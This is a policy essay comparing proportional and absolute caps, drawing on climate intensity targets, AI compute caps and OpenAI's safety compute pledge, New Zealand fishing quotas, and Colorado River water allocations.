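The closest thing to a test comes from climate policy, where governments have long argued over whether to cap a country's emissions or its emission intensity (emissions per unit of GDP). An intensity cap is a proportional cap with GDP in place of capacity. The ideal limit is uncertain mainly because nobody knows in advance how much a country would emit without a policy, and hence how much it would have to cut.

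Ellerman and Sue Wing simulated both kinds of cap for Germany in 2010, using an economic model developed at MIT. They set the caps so that both allowed 215 million tonnes of carbon if GDP grew as expected, at 2.4% a year from 1995. They then tried growth of 3.7% and 0.7%.

| GDP growth | Absolute cap: carbon price, welfare loss | Intensity cap: emissions allowed, carbon price, welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
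| 3.7% | $324, 2.5% | 255 million tonnes, $173, 1.2% |
| 2.4% | $148, 1.0% | 215 million tonnes, $148, 1.0% |
| 0.7% | $0, none | 171 million tonnes, $122, 0.9% |

*Prices are per tonne of carbon in 1995 dollars.*

The absolute cap fixed emissions, but the cost ranged from zero to more than double the expected amount. The intensity cap kept the cost within about 20% of the expected amount, and emissions varied by about as much. When growth was slow, the intensity cap was the stricter of the two, contrary to the common belief that intensity caps are always lenient.

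In this simulation, a higher GDP reliably brought higher emissions, which favours the intensity cap. The evidence from real countries is more mixed. Newell and Pizer used past variation in emissions and GDP in 19 high-emitting countries to estimate the ratio that has to be below about two for an intensity cap to do better. It ranged from 0.9 for South Korea to 4.0 for Japan, with the United States at 1.1, China at 1.4 and India at 2.6. For a cap close to a country's expected emissions, an intensity target would have been better in nine countries and an absolute one in ten. Stricter caps favour intensity targets more, because a smaller allowance per unit of GDP changes less when GDP changes and so overcorrects less. To account for this, the ratio has to be multiplied by the fraction of emissions that the cap still allows. With a 30% cut, intensity targets would have been better in 15 of the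 19 countries.

Sue Wing and colleagues asked which cap would have kept the required cuts closer to expectations in 14 countries in 1980, 1990 and 1999. The intensity cap was clearly better in 31 of the 42 cases and the absolute cap in 6, while the other 5 depended on how strict the cap was. In developing countries, the intensity cap was better in almost every case. In several rich countries, the high energy prices of the 1970s and early 1980s broke the link between GDP and emissions, so a government that relied on the earlier correlation would have chosen the wrong cap.

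That count probably overstates the case for intensity caps, since it assumes that governments forecast by extending past trends. The same researchers also used the US Department of Energy's successive forecasts for 2000 and 2010, which reflect what a government would actually have expected. Among seven economies, only the European members of the OECD and the former Soviet Union clearly favoured intensity caps in both sets of forecasts. Japan and Mexico clearly favoured absolute caps for 2010, and partial indexing was mostly the best choice for the rest. China's forecasts for 2000 show why a high correlation may not be enough. The correlation between the GDP and emission forecasts was 0.64, but their coefficients of variation were 0.148 and 0.061. For a cap close to expected emissions, a fully indexed limit would have been justified only if the correlation exceeded half the ratio of those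 coefficients, which is 1.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Marschinski and Edenhofer show that the effects of the two caps can vary widely by country. They supposed that China, India and Russia had each adopted a 2010 target equal to the emissions, or the emission intensity, that American forecasters predicted in 1999. For China, the forecasts of both emissions and GDP turned out about 30% too low. An absolute cap would have required an unplanned cut of 29%, and an intensity cap almost none. For Russia, the emissions forecast was 10% too low and the GDP forecast 42% too low, so an intensity cap would have allowed 55% more than Russia emitted. India would have had 32% to spare under an intensity cap and 4% under an absolute one.

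They conclude that absolute caps are the robust choice for a cautious policymaker, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Even with the best degree of indexing, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 13%, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it by 34%. If the correlation turns out to be zero, full indexing can easily double the variance. A regulator with little data on the correlation therefore risks more by indexing fully than it could gain.

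The form of a cap can also affect how strict a limit people will accept. Jotzo and Pezzey, in *Optimal intensity targets for emissions trading under uncertainty*, modelled a global treaty among 18 regions that choose their own commitments. When targets were indexed to growth to the best degree, total emission cuts were up to 20% larger than under absolute caps. Governments that fear an unexpectedly high cost will commit to larger cuts if the target adjusts to growth. Comparing caps that are equally strict on average leaves out this effect, which may matter a good deal wherever a cap needs the consent of those it limits.

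China has used intensity targets for two decades. Its current plan requires a 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2025 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030 under new climate plan* (2026). Emissions could then rise by about 6% over the five years if GDP grows by 5% a year, but would have to fall by about 4% if it grows by 3%. Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* criticises the plan because intensity targets let emissions rise, as this one would at 5% growth. The government also speaks of "dual control" of total emissions and intensity, which would amount to the lower of two caps, but Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the plan points out that it sets no absolute cap, so only the proportional one has a number so far.

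The previous five-year target, an 18% cut in intensity by 2025, shows that an intensity target can be demanding even when emissions have stopped growing. Carbon Brief's analysis, *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*, dates the start of the plateau to March 2024 and estimates that intensity fell by only 12% over the five years. The government's annual figures implied a similar reduction of 12.4%. Myllyvirta reports in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* that the plan published in March 2026 gave the reduction over the same period as 17.7%, after the government changed which emissions it counted.

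## How does the way the total is measured change a proportional cap?

China's revision of its carbon figures added about five percentage points to its reported progress without reducing emissions. A revision could similarly change a proportional cap on computing power without any change in actual capacity, because the cap is a percentage of a measured total. If the measured total is M and the permitted share is s, the cap is sM, whatever the true capacity C is.

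Suppose an inspector finds only 80,000 H100s in a cluster that has 100,000. A cap of 20% of the total then falls from 20,000 to 16,000. A 20% undercount lowers any proportional cap by 20%, while an absolute cap of 20,000 does not change.

Both caps, however, require someone to count the capped user's chips. If the inspector misses a fifth of them, a user with 25,000 appears to hold 20,000 and to comply with the absolute cap. If the inspector misses a fifth of everyone's chips, the proportional cap still works, because its limit of 16,000 counted chips corresponds to 20,000 real ones. A proportional cap is therefore too strict or too loose when the inspector counts a larger or smaller share of the user's chips than of everyone else's. Regulators will probably know the capped company best, which would make the cap too strict.

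### What counts in the total

The total normally includes the user's own chips, so buying chips slightly raises the user's limit. If the user holds x chips, everyone else holds R, and the cap is a share s of the total, then x ≤ s(x + R), which rearranges to x ≤ sR/(1 − s). With a 25% cap, the limit is a third of R. If everyone else has 60,000 chips, the user may hold 20,000, which is a quarter of the resulting 80,000. If the 25% applied only to everyone else's chips, the limit would be 15,000.

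In an earlier example, a user under a 20% cap paid for 10,000 extra chips in someone else's data centre, which raised its own limit by 2,000. Once it buys 2,000 chips for itself, the total rises again, and the limit eventually settles 2,500 chips above its starting point.

The effect is larger when a government caps several big users at once. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they held equal amounts, about 14% each, and a government capped each at 10% of the total. If they sold the excess to other owners, the total would stay the same and each would keep 10% of it. If they switched the excess off, and the total counted only working chips, the caps would shrink and each company would have to cut again. They could stop when each had 5.8% of the original total, which would be 10% of what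 remained. For n equal users under the same cap, the limit is sR/(1 − ns), as long as ns is below 1.

The total also depends on which company each chip is counted under. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so adding the developers' declarations to those of the cloud companies would count many chips twice. Even a count based on use has borderline cases. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's fleet. Its estimate for OpenAI excludes that compute, but its estimate for Anthropic includes the equivalent, because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A 5% cap would be 87,000 H100s if the total excluded Microsoft's use and up to 109,000 if it included it.

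A developer whose cap is a share of its own chips can raise the cap by buying cheap ones. Suppose it may use 5% of its 100,000 chips for research, or 5,000. If it buys 40,000 cheap chips for other work, its total grows to 140,000 and its research limit to 7,000. It has to buy 20 chips for each extra research chip, which would be wasteful if the new ones sat idle. If they pay for themselves by serving customers, however, the higher limit costs nothing, and the developer can use the best chips on the market for its research.

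Some companies could raise their cap without buying more chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that also use chips for work such as recommending advertisements. If those chips count toward the total, the limit on AI research rises as the advertising business grows. Epoch AI tries to exclude them but says the distinction is not always clear, and auditors of research compute would also have to make this distinction.

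### The unit

Inflating the total with cheap chips works best if the total is a number of chips. Adding 40,000 A100s then raises the research limit by 2,000. If the total is measured in H100-equivalents, each A100 counts as 0.32, so the same chips add only 12,800 to the total and raise the limit by 640.

A chip count also favours users with newer hardware. Suppose half of a cluster's 100,000 chips are H100s and the other half A100s, for a total of 66,000 H100-equivalents. A user allowed 20% of the chips can take 20,000 H100s, which is 30% of the computing power. A cap of 20% of the H100-equivalents would limit the same user to 13,200 H100s.

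Because H100-equivalents leave out memory, Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training. A user who mainly runs finished models could do more under the same cap by choosing chips that do that work better than their rating suggests.

A cap based on megawatts also has to define which power use counts. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 covered only computing equipment, that implies the 1.74 million H100-equivalents above. If it included cooling and other overheads, the figure is just over 1 million. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to the narrower definition. If a regulator set a percentage of "OpenAI's power" without saying whether to include overheads, a large part of the limit would be open to dispute.

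### When the total is measured

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, if a regulator updated the total once a year, a limit set at 20% of capacity would shrink to 6.7% of capacity by the next update, when the limit would triple overnight. With quarterly updates, it would shrink only to about 15% before each update.

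It also matters whether the total is measured on a single day or over a longer period, because users can rent chips for the day of the count. According to Epoch AI, an hour on an H100-equivalent cost about $2 in 2024. At that price, the developer in the padding example could rent 40,000 H100s for one day for $1.9 million and raise its research limit by 2,000 for the year. Renting 2,000 H100s for the whole year would cost $35 million, so raising the limit would cost much less than renting the extra chips it allows, even if short rentals cost several times the usual rate. If the total were an average over the year, the developer would have to rent all 40,000 for the whole year to get the same increase, at a cost of about $700 million.

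But an average has the lag described earlier. A cumulative total, such as the one in the US export rule for Nvidia's H200 chip, avoids the lag but still includes chips that have failed.

If the total is measured on a single fixed date, a proportional cap is an absolute cap. "20% of the chips working on 1 January 2026" is a fixed number of chips, even if nobody has written the number down.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

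On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. This pledge entitled safety research to a share of compute instead of capping it, which reverses the incentive, because a company that owes a percentage benefits from a small total.

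OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured, or whether "secured" included chips it had contracted for but not yet received. If it had secured 103,000 H100-equivalents by July, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023, the 20% pledge would have been about 20,600. That would have been 5.3% of the 386,000 OpenAI was using a year later and 1.2% of its fleet at the end of 2025. Without the words "to date", the pledge would have grown to about 350,000 by then.

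The phrase "over the next four years" was also ambiguous. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the last year. Under the same assumption about the fleet, 5% a year would have been about 5,000 H100-equivalents at a time.

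Six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and leaders routinely refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

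These accounts are good evidence that the team was short of chips, but they don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The article gives no chip numbers, and the four years run until July 2027, so a company that left most of the spending until the end could still have claimed to be on schedule. The pledge was also for a research problem rather than one team. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

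OpenAI did respond when five US senators wrote to it that summer. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz as *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. This wording left out the date. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company's letter also said the commitment had always covered safety work across OpenAI. A day later Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts throughout the company, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024).

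A year later, Altman's version of the promise no longer tied the percentage to 2023, which would make it far more generous. But spending on safety in general could now count, not just research on superintelligence. The original announcement had described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so counting that existing work towards the 20% would have made the promise much easier to keep. If OpenAI had promised a named team 5,000 H100s at all times, outsiders could still have disputed whether that was enough, but an auditor could have quickly checked whether the team received them.

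### How well totals are known

Whoever measures the total may have a stake in the result. A capped company gains if the total is overestimated, and its rivals may gain if it is underestimated. One of the main sources for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of the figure for OpenAI. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap, but Epoch AI treats the memo as potentially biased and allows for a larger error.

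Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025 show how much this uncertainty would affect a cap. The last column shows a cap of 5% of each total.

| Developer | Estimated compute | 90% range | A 5% limit, with its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 87,000 (63,000–109,000) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 79,000 (50,000–127,000) |
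| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 60,000 (42,000–86,000) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 50,000 (30,000–82,000) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 31,000 (28,000–35,000) |

*In H100-equivalents.*

Even the ranges involve judgement. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that its researchers use "some guesswork" to assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, then draw many samples and report the middle 90% of the results. The estimate also depends on the method. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, Epoch AI got 384,000 H100-equivalents from disclosed power and 506,000 from reported cloud spending, so a percentage limit would be nearly a third higher under the second method. For the end of 2025, the two methods agreed to within about 6%.

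Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a cumulative global total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to January 8, 2026.

In most of Epoch AI's ranges, the top is twice the bottom, which is enough uncertainty to reverse the earlier comparison between the two caps. In that comparison, the proportional cap's expected squared error was as low as 4 million and the absolute cap's was 16 million. If these are 90% ranges, a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21%. Measurement error of that size, if it is independent of true capacity, adds about 19 million to the proportional cap's expected squared error, which makes the absolute cap better at any correlation.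 If an operator can count its own cluster with a standard deviation of 5%, the measurement error adds only about 1 million. A steady error does less harm, because a regulator who knows the count is always 20% too low can raise the percentage to compensate.

Estimates of one country's compute can change a lot when researchers change their model. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in April 2026 that more than a third of China's compute was remote, meaning that Chinese companies rented it abroad. In an article written from the standpoint of November 2026, ChinaTalk uses a new model that puts the share at roughly a fifth. If the revision came entirely from finding more chips inside China, it raised the estimate of China's total by about two thirds or more. A cap set as a percentage of that total would have risen by the same proportion, even if no new chips had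 been installed. If only compute suitable for training the most advanced models is counted, the remote share is again a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative.

### Registries, inspections and audits

A government could measure the total better than outside researchers by using its legal powers to require owners to register every AI chip and report each sale or move. The easiest place to start is the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that tracking new chips from the factory would remain feasible even if small clusters became dangerous. They are more pessimistic about finding existing chips whose owners want to hide them.

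Leaving older chips out of a registry matters less to the measured total as the world's stock of computing power grows. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a registry that covered only new chips would include about 62% of all computing power after one year and 85% after two. A proportional cap based on the registry would be far too strict at first and would loosen quickly as the registry grew.

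The result also depends on how much evidence the registry requires. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified facilities housing only 15% of the total.

| Chips counted | Number | 20% of that number | As a share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimated chips | 20.2 million | 4.0 million | 20% |
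| Those traced to named owners | 15.7 million | 3.1 million | 15.5% |
| Those in identified facilities | 3.0 million | 0.6 million | 3% |

The last row understates what a government could find, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources.

Inspectors could check that registered chips exist and stay where their owners say they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin at once if governments allowed access. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay shows approximately how far away a chip is. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

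Neither method would find an undeclared data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A hundred sites just below that size could hold almost a million H100s. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips through the supply chain, especially since developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

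Company audits can fill some of the gaps. An auditor can compare a manufacturer's shipments with its customers' purchases, and check rental contracts to see who uses chips that someone else owns. For a cap on a year's computation, the auditor also needs to know what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a record of each chip's activity. A verifier would rerun some of the declared jobs and check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. To protect commercial secrets, the jobs would have to be rerun in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They expect most of the technical methods they survey to need years of development.

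Chips missing from the registry would lower every proportional limit. Suppose one user of the 100,000-chip cluster hides 10,000 chips. The measured total falls to 90,000, and the 20% limit falls from 20,000 to 18,000. Each honest user with 20,000 chips must give up 2,000, while the dishonest user can declare 18,000 and hold 28,000. Under an absolute cap of 20,000, the dishonest user could hold 30,000, but honest users would not have to give any up.

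A company that is well below its own limit could leave chips unregistered just to lower a rival's limit. But the honest users have a reason to look for unregistered chips, since finding 10,000 would raise each user's limit by 2,000. Under an absolute cap, they would gain no compute by reporting anyone.

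## What have fisheries and rivers shown about fixed amounts and shares?

Fisheries managers and states that share rivers have far more experience than AI regulators with dividing a total that is hard to measure. New Zealand issued fishing quotas in tonnes in 1986 and changed them to shares of the permitted catch in 1990. Seven US states still divide the Colorado River under a 1922 agreement that promised fixed volumes of water, which the river no longer supplies.

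### New Zealand's quotas in tonnes

On 1 October 1986, New Zealand gave its commercial fishers individual transferable quotas, which were tradable rights to catch a set weight of one species in one area every year, forever. The government also set a total permitted catch for each stock, and the quotas were supposed to add up to that total. A quota capped its owner's catch, but it was also an entitlement that the government had to honour.

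Suppose the permitted catch is 1,000 tonnes, fishers own quota for all of it, and scientists then find that the stock can support only 600. The 1986 law let the minister either buy 400 tonnes of quota or cut every holder's quota by 40%. According to a legal history published by option4, a recreational fishing group, the government had to compensate holders at fair market value for a compulsory cut. The government paid either way, so it carried the risk that there were fewer fish than expected.

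Officials accepted this risk because they thought the first catch limits were cautious and the government could sell more quota as stocks recovered. They also hoped that fixed tonnages would encourage investment. At first this seemed to work. *ITQs in New Zealand* (Mace and Sissenwine, 1992) reports that the government sold or leased quota for 145,700 tonnes in the first three years, for NZ$84.2 million. But 131,000 tonnes of that was hoki. The government had raised the hoki catch limit from 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes, partly because of a single acoustic survey that turned out to be a gross overestimate.

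The government already knew that buying quota back was expensive. It had based inshore quotas on past catches, and for 21 species the resulting claims exceeded the permitted catch. It invited fishers to name a price for giving up some of their claims. According to *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota*, a history on the fisheries ministry's website, buying even 60% of the necessary reduction at those prices would have cost NZ$100 million. The government bought what it could at a lower price, then held a second round at about 20% less. It warned that uncompensated cuts would follow, which it could do because the quotas were still provisional. In total it spent NZ$42.4 million on 15,700 tonnes, or about NZ$2,700 a tonne, and removed another 9,500 tonnes through proportional cuts.

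The government probably spent much of that money on quota for fish that nobody would have caught. Fishers claimed 12,200 tonnes of snapper but had caught only 8,600 in the year before the system began, so more than half of the 5,700 tonnes of snapper quota that the government removed was for fish they had not been catching. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that fishers inflated their catch records in anticipation of quotas, which is also a problem for pro rata division. About a thousand successful appeals then raised total quota above the original catch limits by 10% on average, and by 36% for snapper. Each successful appeal added to the total because quotas were fixed tonnages, whereas if they had been shares of a fixed catch, it would have reduced everyone else's quota instead.

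The system failed with orange roughy, a deepwater fish that reproduces so slowly that fishers can sustainably take only about 2% of the original stock each year. By 1990, the permitted catch for the largest stock was three times the most optimistic estimate of its sustainable catch. Mace and Sissenwine estimated that buying back enough orange roughy quota would cost NZ$60–150 million, when the entire budget for fisheries research, management and enforcement was about NZ$30 million a year.

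Two safeguards that might have made this affordable had failed. Early plans included a fund to save the proceeds of quota sales for later purchases, but the government never set it up and spent the money elsewhere. The ministry had also meant to charge quota holders an annual rental high enough to absorb most of the profit from fishing, which would have kept the price of quota low. *Building on Progress* (Pearse, 1991), a review for the fisheries minister, found that the rentals had not done this and that the price buyers paid for quota included the expected profits. In the first three years, the government bought no quota to reduce a catch limit, although several assessments called for reductions.

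### The change to shares

On 1 April 1990, Parliament transferred the risk to the fishers. Under the *Fisheries Amendment Act 1990*, when the minister lowers a catch limit, the government first cancels any spare quota it holds and then reduces everyone else's by the same percentage. In the example above, a fisher with 100 tonnes would now have 60, with no lasting right to payment. If the limit rises, fishers who lost quota in the original pro rata cuts get theirs back first, and all holders share the rest in proportion. The law also reduces leased quota by the same percentage and protects the owner from claims for breach of contract.

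The industry agreed to the change in return for compensation for cuts made between October 1989 and September 1994. The minister, two industry bodies and the Maori Fisheries Commission had to agree on a price per tonne for each stock, or go to arbitration. Fishers who lost orange roughy quota could, within limits, take five tonnes of squid quota for each tonne lost. The total payout could not exceed the rentals the government collected over those five years, plus interest. If hoki limits fell far enough, the maximum also included some later rentals. Pearse put the rentals at roughly NZ$20 million a year.

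This ceiling on compensation was tied to a total that could shrink. Most of the rentals came from orange roughy, hoki and squid, the species most likely to face large cuts. Mace and Sissenwine pointed out that larger cuts would therefore leave less money for compensation. When the payments fell short of what fishers expected, the industry sued for NZ$150 million and later settled out of court.

Once the government no longer had to pay to buy back quota, it reduced some catch limits. By late 1991, it had lowered the hoki limit from 250,000 to 200,000 tonnes and the orange roughy limits from 12,000 to 1,900 tonnes on the Challenger Plateau and from 32,800 to 23,800 tonnes on the Chatham Rise. Most other limits stayed the same, partly because scientists had too little data to justify a change. The reduced Chatham Rise limit was still about three times the estimated sustainable level of 7,000–9,000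 tonnes. The government had agreed to lower it by 5,000 tonnes a year, but postponed the reductions while the industry opposed them. Shares had shifted the cost of cuts from the government to fishers, which gave fishers more reason to oppose them.

Pearse thought this conflict was built into the new system, because the government chose the catch limit while quota holders bore the consequences. He also considered a share a less secure and less valuable property right than a fixed tonnage. But owning a percentage of all future catches gives fishers a reason to pay for research and let stocks recover. The ministry's history makes the same points about risk and incentives. Neither source measures how much the change affected investment or fish numbers.

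Experts also disagreed about how well the quota system had worked overall. Pearse credited it with better management of stocks, while Mace and Sissenwine called its conservation record "not good". In 1988–89, fishers caught only 66% of the total allowed, which means many quotas did not limit the catch and would have done little for conservation whether they were set as fixed amounts or shares.

### The Colorado's promised volumes

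The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divides the river at Lee Ferry, Arizona, into an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). It allotted each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The allotments were based on an estimated average inflow of about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, which brought the commitments to 16.5 million and still seemed to leave a margin.

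The early record came from unusually wet years. Natural flow, the amount that would pass Lee Ferry if nobody upstream stored or diverted any water, has averaged a little over 12 million acre-feet a year since 2000. The commitments to the states and Mexico therefore exceed that flow by about a third, and the states have covered much of the gap by drawing down their two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead.

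The compact also determines who bears a shortfall, but the upper and lower states disagree about what it requires. It bars the upper states from causing the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below a total of 75 million acre-feet over any ten consecutive years. The lower states read this as a promise to deliver the water. On that reading, if natural flow falls from 15 to 12 million acre-feet a year, the lower states still receive 7.5 million and the amount left for the upper states falls from 7.5 to 4.5 million. A 20% drop in the river's flow would therefore cut the upper states' water by 40%. The upper states reply that they promised only not to cause a shortfall through their own use, and that they are not responsible for a drier climate.

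The ten-year total has not yet fallen below 75 million acre-feet. The Colorado Department of Natural Resources puts the measured flow for the ten years to September 2025 at slightly more than 84 million. If the upper states also owe half of Mexico's water, as the Lower Basin argues, the requirement rises to 82.5 million and the margin is only about 1.5 million.

When the upper states divided their part of the Colorado River in 1948, they could not be sure how much water would be left after they met their obligations downstream. So they gave Arizona, which has a small area above Lee Ferry, a fixed 50,000 acre-feet and split the rest by percentage: 51.75% to Colorado, 23% to Utah, 14% to Wyoming and 11.25% to New Mexico. If the Upper Basin can use 7.5 million acre-feet, Colorado is entitled to about 3.86 million. If the basin can use only 5 million, Colorado's amount falls to about 2.56 million,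 and no state has to renegotiate. The percentages have been easy to keep to so far, because the four states together have never used their full 7.5 million.

The lower Colorado River states have fixed annual volumes of water: 4.4 million acre-feet for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 0.3 million for Nevada. A 1968 federal law gives the canal that supplies central Arizona lower priority than California, so Arizona bears most of the loss in a shortage.

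### What researchers have found about river agreements

American states have signed many such compacts, some with fixed volumes and some with percentages. In *The Interstate River Compact as a Water Allocation Mechanism*, Lewis (who also published as Lynne Bennett), Howe and Shope (2000) compared how each kind divides water with the division that would be best for the whole basin without a compact. They note that most of the 21 compacts then in force in the western states were of these two types, and that the rivers vary widely in hydrology and economics.

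A simple model, separate from theirs, shows why those differences matter. Water does the most good when one more acre-foot is worth the same in both states, since otherwise moving some from one to the other would create value. Suppose that each state's value for an extra acre-foot rises at a constant rate as its supply falls, and that this rate is three times as high downstream, perhaps because cities there have few ways to save water. The downstream state should then bear only a quarter of any shortfall.

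If the two states normally get 5 units each and the flow drops from 10 to 8, the best division is 4.5 downstream and 3.5 upstream. A fixed delivery of 5 gives the downstream state half a unit too much and a 50% share gives it half a unit too little, so the two rules are equally inefficient. The fixed volume is better if the downstream state's line is even steeper, and the share is better if it is less steep. An earlier dissertation, *Economics of interstate river compacts*, likewise finds that a compact's rule determines how much the value of water differs between states as flows change.

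The evidence on compliance is clearer. In *The interstate river compact*, Bennett and Howe (1998) combined theory with data from the western compacts and found that upstream states were more likely to comply when they owed a percentage than when they owed a fixed volume. This may be because a fixed delivery is hardest to make when the upstream state needs the water most, and that state can take the water before it flows downstream. If the flow in the two-state example drops to 6, a fixed delivery of 5 leaves the upstream state with 1 unit, while an equal split leaves it with 3.

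Percentages do not prevent every dispute, however. The Republican River compact between Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska rescales each state's allocation when the water supply differs from the original estimate by more than 10%, and the Rio Grande compact adjusts upstream deliveries to measured flows. Both still led to Supreme Court lawsuits, largely because farmers were pumping groundwater that would otherwise have reached the river. Tying allocations to the flow helps less when users can take water before it is measured. *Climate Change and Compact Breaches* (2020) rates the Republican River compact as only somewhat adequate for the effects of climate change, and the Rio Grande compact as inadequate.

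### The proposal to share natural flow

In June 2025, negotiators for the Colorado River states made public a plan to replace fixed releases from Lake Powell with a share of recent supply. Each year's release would be a percentage of the average natural flow at Lee Ferry over the previous three years, according to Aspen Journalism. According to the Pagosa Daily Post's *Dim View of Colorado River Too Optimistic?*, Arizona's water director, Tom Buschatzke, presented the plan as a way to share the risk of a drying river.

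The states never agreed on a percentage. A 60% share would equal the old 7.5 million acre-feet when natural flow was 12.5 million, which is close to the recent average.

| Natural flow | Fixed release: Lower Basin, left upstream | 60% release: Lower Basin, left upstream |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5, 7.5 | 9, 6 |
| 12.5 | 7.5, 5 | 7.5, 5 |
| 10 | 7.5, 2.5 | 6, 4 |

*In millions of acre-feet a year, assuming steady flow and ignoring storage, evaporation and deliveries to Mexico.*

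At a flow of 12.5 million acre-feet a year, each extra percentage point of the flow moves 125,000 acre-feet a year from one basin to the other, which is half of what Nevada will receive in 2027.

The three-year average would give farmers and cities some warning of a cut, but like any rolling average it would lag behind the river's actual flow. If natural flow were 14, 11 and then 5 million acre-feet, the average would be 10 million and a 60% release would be 6 million, more than the river's entire flow in the latest year. The difference would have to come from Lake Powell, which now has little water to spare.

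Natural flow also has to be calculated, by adding estimates of upstream use and changes in storage to the flow at the gauge. E&E News' *Inside the ‘revolutionary’ new Colorado River proposal* identifies the accuracy and timeliness of that figure as an issue. If the calculation missed some of the water that upstream farmers used, the figure would be too low, and so would the amount owed downstream.

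Each basin also had a larger objection to terms the other might accept. The lower states did not want to give up a fixed promise unless the upper states agreed to binding limits on their own use, because a release formula would be of little use if the water never reached Lake Powell. The upper states said they already take less in dry years because many of their farms depend on that year's snowmelt and have no large reservoir above them. They did not want the percentage to become a new delivery requirement that forced further cuts.

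### The river in late 2026

The seven states missed a February 2026 federal deadline for a new agreement. On May 1, Arizona, California and Nevada submitted their own plan for operations through 2028, according to Maven's Notebook (2026). KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reported that by late July, combined storage in Lake Powell and Lake Mead was at its lowest since 1957, before Lake Powell existed.

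On August 21, the Interior Department imposed a ten-year framework for the Colorado River to replace rules that expire at the end of the year. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) describes the guidelines for 2027 and 2028, which reduce the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year.

| State | Normal amount | Amount in 2027 and 2028 | Cut | Cut if pro rata |
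|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4.40 | 3.96 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Arizona | 2.80 | 2.04 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Nevada | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*In millions of acre-feet a year.*

These cuts are a compromise between pro rata division, which would have taken far more from California, and strict legal priority, which would have taken nothing from it. The Upper Basin faces no mandatory cuts, only a voluntary conservation target of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year.

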